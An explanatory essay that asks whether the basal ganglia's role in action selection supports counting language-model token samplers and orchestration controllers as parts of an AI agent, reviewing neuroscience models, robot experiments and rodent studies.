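# Basal ganglia action selection as a precedent for counting samplers and controllers as part of an AI agent

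## The basal ganglia, the token sampler and the argument that links them

The basal ganglia are a group of connected nuclei, or clusters of nerve cells, deep in the brain beneath the cortex. Every living vertebrate has them, including the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from the main vertebrate line about 560 million years ago. Humphries (2014), in *Basal Ganglia*, infers from this long survival that the circuit solves some problem common to all vertebrates, and names action selection, the problem of deciding what to do next, as the best current candidate.

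Some software also has parts that select. A common kind of AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network that scores possible continuations of a text. In the surrounding code, a token sampler uses these scores to choose one token (a word or piece of a word), and an orchestration controller determines what the system calls next, with what input, and when to stop. It is unclear whether this code is part of the agent or only equipment. The basal ganglia look like a useful precedent because many neuroscientists think they select among actions, and nobody doubts that they are part of the animal.

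### Cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus

Almost the entire cortex sends excitatory signals to the striatum, the largest of the basal ganglia and their main input. From there, signals run directly or through other nuclei to output neurons that fire constantly, at around 60 spikes a second in primates (Humphries and Gurney, 2021, *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*). These neurons are inhibitory, so at rest they suppress the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex, and movement centres in the brainstem. Striatal activity can briefly quieten some of the output neurons, which frees their targets to act, an effect called disinhibition. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, compares this to a green traffic light, which lets waiting cars go but doesn't push them.

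On this view, the basal ganglia select among actions that other systems propose. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, start from the "selection problem", which arises whenever two or more systems seek the same limited resource at once. Their example is a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. They argue that systems that can specify an action probably exist at every level of the brain and spinal cord, and have their own direct connections to the motor system. Standing inhibition from the basal ganglia blocks those connections, and disinhibition unblocks the one for whichever command has the strongest support. A later computer model, *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (2024), separates the roles more sharply. The cortex predicts an action, and the basal ganglia learn from reward whether to let it go ahead.

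The clinical evidence roughly fits the idea that the basal ganglia select movements and other circuits generate them. In Parkinson's disease the striatum loses its supply of dopamine, and patients have trouble starting movements. In Huntington's disease striatal neurons die, and limbs move unpredictably and uncontrollably. Yet Humphries and Gurney point out that damage to the basal ganglia does not prevent movement, which is what one would expect if other circuits generate it.

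Much of the nervous system works without this kind of selection. When a hand touches a hot stove, a signal travels along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord, crosses to a motor nerve through a few connecting cells, and makes the arm pull back before the person feels pain. This pathway is called a reflex arc. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of brains with language-model agents, classes spinal reflexes among the body's fast, low-level controllers and attributes arbitration among competing actions to loops through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. In the simplest reflex arc, one signal triggers one movement, so there is nothing to arbitrate. The reflex arc is a useful test case because it is clearly part of the animal but hardly a selector.

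### One cycle of a language-model agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support agent that handles a refund dispute. The agent has tools for looking up a customer, checking whether a refund is due, issuing credit and passing the case to a human. At the start of a round, the software combines the customer's request, the conversation so far, the refund policy and the list of tools into one text, the context. From the context, the network computes logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The token sampler converts the logits into probabilities and selects one token, often by a pseudo-random draw, though some settings always select the highest-scoring token. The software appends that token to the context, the network computes new logits, and the process repeats until the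 output is complete.

Even a short output involves many of these picks. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. The logits give nearly all of these sequences almost no probability, but the sampler still determines which of the rest the system produces.

Next comes the controller's turn. It parses the finished text into an action, say a call to the account-lookup tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the stored state. In symbols, round *r* goes

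S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1},

where S is the state, Y the model's output, A the action, O the observation that comes back, and S_{r+1} the state with which the next round begins. Different tokens in Y can lead to different actions, so that one run checks the account first while another asks the customer a question. Engineers also write rules into the controller that the network never sees unless the controller puts them into the context. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives as examples the rules for retrying and for stopping. Some controllers go further and have the model propose several actions, attach a value to each and then pick one, a cycle that Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, treat as the agent's own decision procedure.

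### The argument in five lines

The step from the brain to the software runs as follows.

1. The basal ganglia select among actions proposed elsewhere.
2. The basal ganglia are part of the agent, here the animal.
3. They are part of it because they select.
4. Token samplers and orchestration controllers select in the same way.
5. So token samplers and orchestration controllers are part of the AI agent.

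No author seems to have stated all five lines, so the argument is a reconstruction from literatures that mostly have little to do with each other. Line 1 comes from neuroscience, where it has wide support but is not settled. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* lists as one of the field's central questions whether the basal ganglia pick a single action or adjust many movements by degrees and leave the final selection to circuits downstream. Even Redgrave and colleagues deny that the basal ganglia do all the selecting, and think some selection probably happens throughout the brain. Line 2 is so obvious that people rarely argue for it. Line 4 has to draw on technical descriptions of agent software, and line 5 is often just how engineers talk.

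*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* comes closest to linking action selection in the brain with action selection in AI agents. It cites Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney on arbitration in the brain, and it describes language-model agents as systems that can move action selection out of the learned network and into an engineered program. But it contrasts the brain, where dense two-way connections tie prediction to selection, with the software, where a narrow channel of text separates them. That contrast could make a reader more doubtful about line 4.

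*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a post on the forum LessWrong about early agents such as AutoGPT, instead compares the basal ganglia to the language model. In a diagram of ACT-R, an older computer model of human cognition, it replaces the component that corresponds to the basal ganglia with a language model, so the network itself selects the next cognitive action. If that mapping is right, there may be no special reason to give that role to the sampler and the controller, and line 4 is about the wrong parts.

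### Why the conclusion needs line 3

Without line 3, line 5 does not follow, because nothing connects the facts in lines 1 and 2, that the basal ganglia select and that they are part of the animal. Those facts may be unrelated. The reflex arc is also part of the animal, but not because it selects anything. Whatever makes it a part (perhaps being living tissue, growing from the same embryo or sharing a blood supply) would also make the basal ganglia a part, even if they only stored memories. None of these things is true of a token sampler, so someone who thinks that only such biological facts count can accept lines 1, 2 and 4 and reject line 5 without contradiction.

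A box on the kitchen counter could detect heat at a cook's fingertip and contract the arm muscles through electrodes, as the reflex arc would. Few people would call the box part of the cook just because it does the arc's job. Anyone who did would presumably think that the arc is part of the cook because of its job. Line 3 is the equivalent claim about the basal ganglia.

The argument needs a strong general rule, something like this: for any component *x* and any agent *a*, if *x* selects among *a*'s candidate actions in the way the basal ganglia do, then *x* is part of *a*. A weaker rule, under which selection counts only when combined with shared tissue, would explain why the basal ganglia are part of the agent but would exclude the sampler.

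A defender might argue more modestly, by analogy, that since samplers resemble the basal ganglia in selecting, they probably also resemble them in being part of an agent. This might persuade some people, but a shared feature supports an analogy only if it bears on the feature in dispute. Samplers and basal ganglia both run on electricity, loosely speaking, but that is little evidence that samplers are part of an agent. The defender would therefore have to assume that selection does bear on being part of an agent, which is a weaker version of line 3.

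### Three meanings of "part of"

The phrase "part of" appears in lines 2, 3 and 5, and the argument works only if it means the same thing each time. The phrase could mean at least three things.

"Part of the agent" could mean part of the organism or machine. The reflex arc, the basal ganglia and the kidneys are all part of the organism. For software, engineers tend to settle the matter by definition. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses "scaffold" or "harness" for "the fixed, non-weight component of the agent", which includes the code that routes tool calls and extracts answers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a scaffold built around a language model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on the company's coding agent, says that the loop of model calls and tool calls is the core of every AI agent. OpenAI even writes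 of "our agent (or 'harness')", as if the controller were the agent and the model something it uses. On such definitions line 5 is true of the controller, regardless of how the brain works. But *Dalek* (2026), a paper on a different design for agents, says that whether the model loop, tools and configuration belong to the agent "depends on framework and deployment". In that case line 5 could be true of some products and not others.

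"Part of" could also mean part of the mechanism that produces a piece of behaviour. The causal test for this is whether altering the component changes the behaviour. If the reflex arc is cut, the hand stays on the stove for longer. The sampler easily passes the same test. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, splits each token step into computing a probability distribution and drawing from it, and interprets a language model "broadly" so that it includes the draw. Settings such as temperature, which control how strongly the draw favours high scores, change the distribution so much that for Beckers they "effectively correspond to different LLMs". But the causal test is too broad. Altering the order database may also change the refund decision, though most people would call the database something the agent consults. Separating components from inputs therefore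 requires a further rule.

The last meaning concerns ownership. In this sense, a component is part of the agent if it helps make an act the agent's own, something the agent did rather than something that happened in it. The reflex arc is part of the cook's body and moves the cook's arm, but the cook did not decide to move it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the example of someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Other people do not usually blame that person in the ordinary way, because the behaviour expresses none of the person's commitments, even though it came from the person's own brain. Keshet argues that the random draw in a token sampler does not make an act the agent's own either, since "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

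Keshet's objection applies to much more than the sampler, though. Keshet argues that to own an action, a system must have states that mean something to the system itself and be able to take the action as its own, and that language models meet neither requirement. If so, the agent has no actions of its own for any component to be part of, and line 5 fails in this sense whatever the basal ganglia do. Functionalists, who think a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, would dispute the first requirement.

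A reader can easily shift between these meanings without noticing. Line 2 is beyond doubt if it means that the basal ganglia are part of the organism. Line 3 is most plausible as a claim about mechanism, where a component counts as a part because of what it does. Line 5 would matter most as a claim about ownership. Someone who accepts each line in the sense that suits it best has not yet accepted the argument. The argument is probably easiest to defend if every line uses the mechanism meaning, but then the box on the kitchen counter also counts, as part of the mechanism that pulls the cook's hand off the stove.

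## How a central selector works in models of the basal ganglia

According to line 1 of the argument, the basal ganglia select among actions proposed elsewhere. By "select", Redgrave and colleagues mean more than picking one option out of several, which a coin toss could also do. They first ask what any mechanism, in an animal or a robot, would need to select well, and then examine whether the anatomy of the basal ganglia meets those requirements.

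### What a good selector has to do

Redgrave and colleagues describe a simplified animal that has to choose between feeding, drinking and escape. The urgency of each behaviour, which they call its salience, depends on the outside world, such as whether food is nearby, and on the animal's internal state, such as how low its energy reserves are. A selector can compare thirst with the sight of a hawk only if something first puts them on the same scale, or "common currency". It can then simply choose the action with the highest salience. Evolution and learning determine how each signal translates into salience. A faint sign of a predator should be enough to interrupt a meal, and grooming, which rarely seems urgent, still has to be selected occasionally.

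Besides comparing saliences, a selector should let a competitor with a slight edge take over quickly and completely, which Redgrave and colleagues call clean switching. It should then keep the losing actions from interfering with the movement, which they call absence of distortion. An animal that moves partly towards food and partly away from a predator will probably neither eat nor escape.

A selector must also avoid dithering. Suppose an animal is about as hungry as it is thirsty. It takes a bite, which leaves it slightly more thirsty than hungry, so it walks to the water. It takes a sip and walks back to the food. Persistence, which means boosting whichever action is already under way, prevents this. If hunger is 0.50 and thirst is 0.49, a boost of 0.10 for feeding keeps the animal eating until hunger falls below 0.39. Positive feedback from the selector to the selected action can supply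 this boost.

Animals can do several things at once, as when a person walks while chewing gum. Redgrave and colleagues therefore expect many selections to run in parallel, with higher levels ruling out bad combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. In their hierarchy, the top level selects a general aim, such as finding food, the middle level selects an action that serves that aim, and the bottom level selects a pattern of muscle activity. Copies of one standard circuit could make the selection at each level.

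### Fixed priority, mutual inhibition and a central switch

Engineers and biologists have proposed several designs that meet at least some of these requirements. The simplest is a fixed order of priority, as in the roboticist Rodney Brooks's "subsumption architecture", where higher layers of control can override lower ones but not the reverse. This is fast and works well for robots with few goals, but the designer must set the ranking in advance, which becomes harder as the number of layers grows. A fixed ranking is also too rigid for an adult vertebrate, because if escape always outranked feeding, a starving animal could never eat within sight of a distant predator.

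Under mutual inhibition, every competitor suppresses every other. A competitor that gains a small lead suppresses its rivals more, which weakens their suppression of it, so the lead grows until one is left. This needs no extra component, but it takes many connections. Each of *n* competitors must connect to each of the others, which takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections, or 90 for ten competitors. With a central switch, each competitor needs only one connection to the switch and one back, a total of 2*n*, or 20 for ten competitors. Adding an eleventh takes 20 new connections under mutual inhibition and two with a central switch.

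A central switch saves connections only when there are more than three competitors. With three, as in the simplified animal, both designs need six connections. A brain has many more competitors, often far apart, and nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. Redgrave and colleagues also argue that a central selector makes the brain more modular. If selection has its own circuit, evolution can alter the circuits that produce movements without disturbing how the animal chooses among them.

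Under mutual inhibition, selection happens without a separate component to do it. Redgrave and colleagues mention invertebrate circuits in which it is hard to tell the neurons that switch between behaviours from those that produce them. An animal built entirely like that would have no separate selector, so the question of whether the selector was part of the agent would not arise. The basal ganglia are therefore a useful precedent for counting a separate piece of code as part of an AI agent only if they are something like a central switch. Redgrave and colleagues think they are, though they also expect mutual inhibition inside the basal ganglia, where it can produce a clear winner without long-distance wiring.

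### How the circuit releases an action

In this account, an action begins with a command system, such as the region of the midbrain that turns the head towards a sudden noise. Its fibres run to the motor centres, and branches carry what may be a copy of the command to the striatum, in this case through the thalamus. The copy has to convey salience as well as the movement. The pattern of active cells may specify the movement, while the overall intensity of firing gives its salience. In monkey motor cortex, the strength of the combined signal affects when the animal moves more than where, which fits this idea but is fairly weak evidence for it.

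Standing inhibition from the output neurons keeps the command from taking effect yet. The sequence then runs roughly like this:

1. Signals reach the subthalamic nucleus, a small excitatory nucleus with widespread connections to the output neurons. It briefly raises inhibition across the board, which can pause whatever the animal is doing.
2. Slightly later, striatal neurons for the most salient action inhibit the output neurons for that same action. This is the direct pathway.
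3. Those output neurons fall quiet, and the command that was already on its way to the motor centres can take effect.
4. The output neurons for the other actions keep firing, or fire faster, so the competing commands stay blocked.

In the indirect pathway, a second group of striatal neurons inhibits the external globus pallidus, which itself inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. This frees the subthalamic nucleus to excite the output neurons, so activity in this pathway tends to block movement. *Models of basal ganglia* (Houk, 2007) describes the classic reading, in which the direct pathway starts wanted actions and the indirect pathway suppresses unwanted ones.

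Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, point out that in monkeys more than 80% of striatal neurons connect to the targets of both the "go" and "stop" pathways. Their simulated circuit selects actions even with this overlap, so selection doesn't seem to need separate pathways. Dunovan and Verstynen (2016), in *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, likewise argue that the pathways compete during a decision rather than working independently.

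Experiments on rats provide some of the best evidence that this circuit gates movements without composing them. When researchers inject a drug that silences the output neurons, the standing inhibition disappears, and the rat turns towards and tries to bite anything that touches its whiskers. It seems unable to resist and, unlike a normal rat, doesn't get used to the touch. Yet it still coordinates its head and mouth well enough to catch a moving object. Redgrave and colleagues infer that circuits outside the basal ganglia do the coordinating. They also cite rats that still groom, feed and defend themselves after losing most of the forebrain, including the cortex, whereas damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts the same behaviours.

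### A simplified version of the 2001 model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned this account into a computer model in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001). Each action has its own channel through the circuit. The channel takes a single number, the salience, as input and outputs a level of inhibition. Each channel lowers its own output and raises the output of the others, a pattern Gurney and colleagues call "off-centre on-surround".

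A much simplified formula shows the principle. For three actions with saliences *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, let

output_i = ½(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − s_i

Saliences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 1.2, and half of that is 0.6. Subtracting each salience in turn gives outputs of 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4. The first action has no inhibition left, so the circuit releases it, and the other two remain blocked. If the second salience now rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the outputs become 0.2, 0.0 and 0.6. The circuit blocks the first action and releases the second, although the salience of the first hasn't changed. (The formula leaves out the standing inhibition that blocks everything when no action has any support. The full model includes it.)

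The simplified formula fails when more actions compete. If two actions with saliences of 0.2 are added to the original three, half the sum rises to 0.8. The lowest output is then 0.2, so no action is released, even though the first action leads by as much as before. Replacing the factor of one half with 0.375 restores the original outputs. A working selector therefore has to turn down the shared inhibition as competitors are added. Gurney and colleagues assign this kind of regulation to a "control pathway", which keeps the "selection pathway" within a range where it can select but does no selecting itself. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) places this regulation in the external globus pallidus, so part of the indirect pathway has a rather different job in the model than in the classic reading.

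A later extension added the loop from the basal ganglia through the thalamus to the cortex and back. With this loop, releasing an action strengthens that action's input, so it tends to persist. In tests by Prescott and colleagues, a competing action sometimes needed as much as 176% of the current action's salience to displace it. They also stress that the selector needs only each option's salience, and no information about what the option is.

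### Waiting for enough evidence

In the simplified example, the saliences are exact and the circuit can act on them at once. Evidence in a real brain is noisy, so an animal that acts too soon will often choose wrongly, but waiting too long wastes time. In *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, Bogacz and Gurney (2007) asked how the circuit could balance speed and accuracy. They studied well-practised tasks, in which the animal already knows which response goes with each stimulus.

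In their model, the cortex adds up the evidence for each action over time. Call the scaled total for action *i* its salience, *y*_i. The basal ganglia output for that action is then

OUT_i = −y_i + ln(Σ_j exp y_j)

The first term comes from the direct pathway, which lowers the output for an action as its own salience rises. The second is the same for every action and comes from the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus. Since *y*_i is the same as ln(exp *y*_i), the formula is a difference between two logarithms, and can be written as

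OUT_i = −ln(exp y_i / Σ_j exp y_j) = −ln P_i

The fraction *P*_i is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Token samplers commonly use it too. Under Bogacz and Gurney's assumptions about the noise, and with no initial preference for any action, *P*_i is the probability that action *i* is correct. The output for each action is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls as confidence rises. The circuit releases an action when that action's output drops below a fixed threshold. For 90% confidence, the threshold is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

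*Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection* gives a convenient example, a trained rat that listens to a series of tones and then presses one of two levers. When the left lever is correct, each tone has a 70% chance of being low and a 30% chance of being high. When the right lever is correct, the chances are reversed. Each low tone therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the left lever by 7/3, and each high tone divides them by the same amount. Only the lead of low tones over high ones matters:

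| Lead of low tones | Probability that left is correct | Output for the left lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.08 |

With the threshold at 0.11, the rat presses the left lever once low tones lead by three. Until then it presses nothing, even though left may have been more likely to be correct since the first tone. The threshold makes the rat wait; the softmax alone would not, because it gives each lever a probability at every moment. The rule includes no random draw, so if two trials with the same correct lever end differently, the tones or the neural signals must have differed.

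The second term in the formula also makes the circuit sensitive to conflict. Suppose the rat has heard five low tones. If it has also heard two high ones, the lead is three and the rat can act. If it has heard four high ones, the lead is one, the probability is only 70%, and the rat should keep listening. A simpler "race" model acts as soon as the total for any option reaches a fixed level, so it would treat the two cases alike.

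For two options, this rule is the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical test that gives the shortest average decision time for a given error rate. For more than two, no test is known to be optimal in this sense, but the version that Bogacz and Gurney use approaches the optimum as the permitted error rate falls towards zero. *Integration of Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Decision-Making Theories of the Basal Ganglia* (Bogacz and Larsen, 2011) reports that in simulations with ten options and 99% accuracy, this version chose about 20% faster than simpler models.

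It may seem unlikely that neurons could compute the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but Bogacz and Gurney found a fairly simple way. Let *T* be the total activity of the subthalamic nucleus. Suppose that each channel there fires at a rate of exp(*y*_i − *G*), where *G* is inhibition from the globus pallidus, and that *G* equals *T* − ln *T*. Adding up the channels gives

T = T · exp(−T) · Σ_j exp y_j

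Dividing both sides by *T* and rearranging leaves *T* = ln(Σ_j exp *y*_j), which is the term the test requires.

The model predicts that the firing of subthalamic neurons should rise exponentially with their input, whereas earlier models had assumed a straight-line or S-shaped relation. Bogacz and Gurney compared this prediction with seven firing curves from two published studies and found a good fit. They also predicted that neurons in the globus pallidus would respond roughly linearly, which matched existing recordings. These matches support the model because Bogacz and Gurney had not used the recordings to derive the equations. But the recordings show how individual neurons respond to injected current, not whether the whole circuit performs the test while an animal chooses. A related model in *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain* (Caballero,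 Humphries and Gurney, 2018) comes closer to showing that, because it reproduces the choices of monkeys that judge which way a field of dots is moving.

### How dopamine trains the circuit

None of this explains how a stimulus comes to support one action over another. In the standard account, dopamine does the teaching. Bogacz and Larsen describe it with an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which learns how much reward to expect after a given stimulus. When the reward *r* arrives, dopamine neurons signal the prediction error

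δ = r − v

where *v* is the expected reward. The circuit then adjusts both the expectation and the strength *w* of the connection between the stimulus and the chosen action:

v ← v + ηδ and w ← w + ηδ

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.1, and an animal that expects half a drop of juice gets a whole one. The error is 0.5, so a connection of strength 0.40 grows to 0.45, and the action will be more salient next time. If no juice arrives, the error is −0.5 and the connection shrinks to 0.35. As the expectation approaches the reward, the error shrinks and learning slows.

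Combining this kind of learning with the statistical test can make the circuit choose the wrong action. Bogacz and Larsen consider a monkey that gets two drops of juice for correctly reporting that dots are moving left, one for correctly reporting that they are moving right, and none for a mistake. Suppose the dots are moving right, and the average sensory signals are 4 for right and 3 for left. If connection strengths are proportional to reward, the circuit computes 4 × 1 for right and 3 × 2 for left, so it will usually choose left and earn nothing. Waiting for more evidence would only make the error more certain. Bogacz and Larsen show that the circuit avoids this error if connection strengths are limited to between zero and one, as long as the monkey identifies the stimulus correctly and sometimes tries other actions. The connection to the best action for each stimulus then rises to one,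 and the others fall to zero.

Dopamine's role as a teaching signal is disputed. Houk lists several objections, including that dopamine neurons also respond to neutral and unpleasant events, and that animals can learn some links between stimulus and reward without dopamine. Redgrave and colleagues also question the timing, because the neurons respond to a new stimulus within 50 to 100 milliseconds, usually before the eyes have moved to look at it, when the animal may not yet know what the stimulus is worth. They suggest that this early burst helps to interrupt current behaviour and prepares connections for change, so dopamine would still have a part in learning.

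### From movements to memories and rules

Large areas of cortex that deal with thought rather than movement also send signals to the basal ganglia, and Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the same kind of circuit settles competition for memory and attention as well as for muscles. They warn that if sights, emotions and memories all contribute to salience, neurons in a selector will respond to all of them. A striatal cell that responds to a face therefore does not show that the basal ganglia recognise faces.

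The best-known extension is to working memory, the brain's short-term store for information in current use. A driver who has just heard "left at the church" must remember the instruction while ignoring the radio, then replace it when the next one comes. These demands conflict, because a store that updates easily is also easy to disrupt. In models that Randall O'Reilly, Michael Frank and colleagues published in 2006, the basal ganglia act as a gate. A "Go" signal lets new information into a part of the prefrontal cortex, and without that signal the old information stays. Houk notes that these models simulate a series of Go or NoGo decisions rather than a choice among several actions. One could still call the gate a selector, since the old and new items compete for the same place in memory, but it is simpler than the selector needed by the animal with three behaviours.

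Caso and Cooper (2020), in *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers*, built a model that selects both rules and movements. It performs a card-sorting test in which people must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the experimenter changes the rule without telling them. The model has three units for the rules and four for the places where a card can go. In Cooper's earlier work, such units inhibited one another directly. In this model, each set sends its activity through simulated basal ganglia, which suppress most of the units and release one or a few. Patients with Parkinson's disease more often stick to the old rule after it has stopped working, and Caso and Cooper varied the model's parameters to simulate this kind of error. If they are right, these patients struggle to switch partly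 because they have difficulty selecting rules.

### What happened in robots

A circuit that handles a list of numbers well might still fail in a body whose movements change its inputs. Prescott and colleagues tested their circuit in a small wheeled robot with a gripper. The task is modeled on the behavior of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar enclosure. At first the robot should keep to the walls. Later, as its simulated fear falls and hunger rises, it should look for foil-covered cylinders (the "food") and carry them to a lit corner.

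Five programs compete for control: finding a wall, following it, finding a cylinder, picking it up and putting it down. Each proposes wheel speeds and gripper positions, and calculates its own salience from the sensors, fear and hunger, using weights that the researchers tuned by hand. The simulated basal ganglia then set a gate for each program,

gate_i = 1 − output_i / c

where *c* is the output when no program has any support, and the gate cannot go below zero or above one. The robot multiplies each proposal by its gate and adds up the results. If one gate is fully open and the rest are closed, it carries out one action. If a second is partly open, it carries out a mixture.

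Prescott and colleagues varied the background level of simulated dopamine, λ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, dopamine multiplies inputs to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and inputs to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ, so a higher level makes it easier to release actions. With λ between 0.20 and 0.28, the robot avoided open space and then foraged successfully in all 30 trials.

With too little dopamine, the gates opened only partway and the robot slowed down. At dopamine levels of 0.12 or below, it failed every trial. At 0.03, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds in each two-minute trial, although its fear and hunger should have been enough to move it. At 0.12, it often stopped picking up a cylinder before it had raised its arm. It then detected the lowered arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended.

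When the dopamine level was too high, losing programs still influenced the robot's movement. Above a level of 0.3, the robot increasingly failed to grip cylinders, and at 0.46 it failed in every trial. It also switched between behaviours more often. One round of avoiding and foraging needs at least seven separate stretches of behaviour, and the robot averaged about 21 at levels of 0.40 and 0.43. The average fell to about nine when the researchers forced the gates to let only the winning program act, so most of the extra switching seems to have come from the losing programs' influence. For instance, while the robot followed a wall, a slight pull towards cylinders could make it drift until its sensors lost the wall. Wall-following then lost its salience, and another program took over.

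The effects of dopamine also depended on salience. When dopamine was low, the robot was more likely to fail if hunger was weak, and when dopamine was high, it was more likely to fail if hunger was strong. The robot's slowness and trouble starting to move resemble Parkinson's disease, which supports the model, but not very strongly, because many other faults could make a robot slow. The successful trials show that the design can control a body, but not that brains use it. A later simulation, *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control*, uses a basal ganglia model to switch a humanoid between walking and moving its arms.

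Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, tested persistence with two equally salient but noisy options. A program that always picked the option with the higher salience at that moment switched 500 times in 1,000 steps, while a version of the basal ganglia model switched twice.

The same study also shows that a good selector can do little if the proposals are poor. Two simulated robots had to find a patch of food, and did best when both were on it. When an evolved neural network had sole control, the robots spent about 59% of their time on the food. When the network had to compete in the basal ganglia model with built-in programs for exploring and for avoiding obstacles, they spent 36% of their time there, even after evolution had adjusted the model's priorities. The built-in programs often took over while the network was searching for food,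 and the avoidance program treated the other robot as an obstacle. Montes-Gonzalez suggests letting the basal ganglia model select among several learned proposals instead, which would be closer to how vertebrates select actions, but has not yet tried it.

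## Whether the basal ganglia choose actions or adjust them

Neurons in the basal ganglia change their firing while an animal chooses. This is weaker evidence for line 1 of the argument than it may seem, because an animal that chooses a lever also has to stop deliberating, start moving and move its paw along some path. The basal ganglia could contribute to any of these without determining which lever the animal presses.

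### Four possible roles

Suppose a mouse has to press one of two levers. If the basal ganglia choose the action, they settle whether the mouse presses left or right. If they time the commitment, they settle when it stops weighing the options and goes with whichever is ahead. They might instead set its vigour, meaning how fast or forcefully it moves, or shape the details, such as the path of its paw. Each role makes its own predictions:

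| Role | What basal ganglia output should follow | What should change if a researcher disturbs it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action | The option the mouse currently favours, even before it commits | Which lever it presses |
| Timing the commitment | The pressure to act, whichever option is ahead | How long it waits |
| Setting vigour | The speed or force of the movement | How fast it gets to the lever |
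| Shaping details | The position and path of the paw | How the paw gets there |

The basal ganglia may well have more than one of these roles, and some of the predictions overlap. A mouse that commits too early will make more mistakes, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the researcher has disturbed how the mouse chooses between levers. A consistent shift towards one lever is better evidence of that.

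### Mice that judge two seconds against eight

Some of the best recent evidence that the basal ganglia choose actions comes from *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* (Li and Jin, 2023). Li and Jin put mice in a box with two levers, which retracted at the start of each trial and came back after either two seconds or eight. A mouse earned sugar water by pressing the left lever after the short wait and the right lever after the long one, and only its first press counted.

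Over 14 days of training, the mice improved from chance to more than 90% correct. On long trials, they also developed a routine of going to the left first, crossing the middle of the box at about four seconds, and then staying on the right, which makes their change of preference visible.

Li and Jin recorded from the substantia nigra pars reticulata, one of the output nuclei of the basal ganglia. Of 261 neurons, 211 changed their firing during correct long trials. In 102 of these, the rate fell steadily as the mouse went from left to right, and in 56 it rose steadily. Li and Jin subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a "net output", which had a correlation of 0.98 with what mice chose when the levers came back after intermediate waits, such as 3.2 or 5 seconds.

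A signal that only tracked time would also match well, because both curves move steadily in one direction over the same few seconds. Li and Jin therefore ran two controls. In the first, they withheld the levers for 16 seconds on a few trials, a wait the mice had never experienced. The neurons whose firing had fallen remained quiet when a mouse stayed on the right, but their firing rose again when it went back to the left. A signal that only tracked time would have continued in the same direction in both cases. In the second control, they reversed the rule while recording from the same neurons, so that a short wait meant right and a long one meant left. The firing patterns reversed too, although the waits and the rewards were the same as before.

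Movement is harder to rule out. The mouse walks towards the lever it currently favours, so reversing the rule also reverses the direction of its walk. Li and Jin point out that the neurons fired differently on correct and incorrect trials even when the mouse chose the same side, so its position can't be the whole explanation. But the mice didn't follow their usual route on incorrect trials, so their movements probably differed too.

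Recordings alone can't show that the basal ganglia cause the choice, so Li and Jin also interfered with each pathway. They used light to excite or silence striatal neurons for the last second before the levers came back, and in other mice they killed the neurons with a toxin. As most theories predict, exciting the direct pathway made the mice more accurate on long trials, and silencing or destroying it made them less accurate on those trials.

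The indirect pathway was more puzzling. In what Li and Jin call the Go/No-go model, it holds back the same action that the direct pathway promotes. In the co-activation model, it holds back the competing actions instead. Neither model predicts all three results:

| What Li and Jin did to the indirect pathway | Correct choices | Go/No-go prediction | Co-activation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited it for one second | Fell | Fall | Rise |
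| Silenced it for one second | Rose | Rise | Fall |
| Destroyed it | Fell | Rise | Fall |

Li and Jin propose that the indirect pathway contains two groups of neurons, one that suppresses competing actions and one that acts as a brake on the favoured action. The first group normally inhibits the second through connections that weaken with heavy use. Briefly exciting the pathway weakens these connections and so strengthens the brake, while briefly silencing the pathway weakens the brake. Destroying the whole pathway also removes the suppression of competing actions, so the mouse chooses badly.

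They built this model to explain their results, so its ability to reproduce them is not much of a test. But the model also predicted that the effect of exciting the indirect pathway on the output neurons would differ between early and late in the wait, while the effect of exciting the direct pathway would not. Further recordings matched both predictions.

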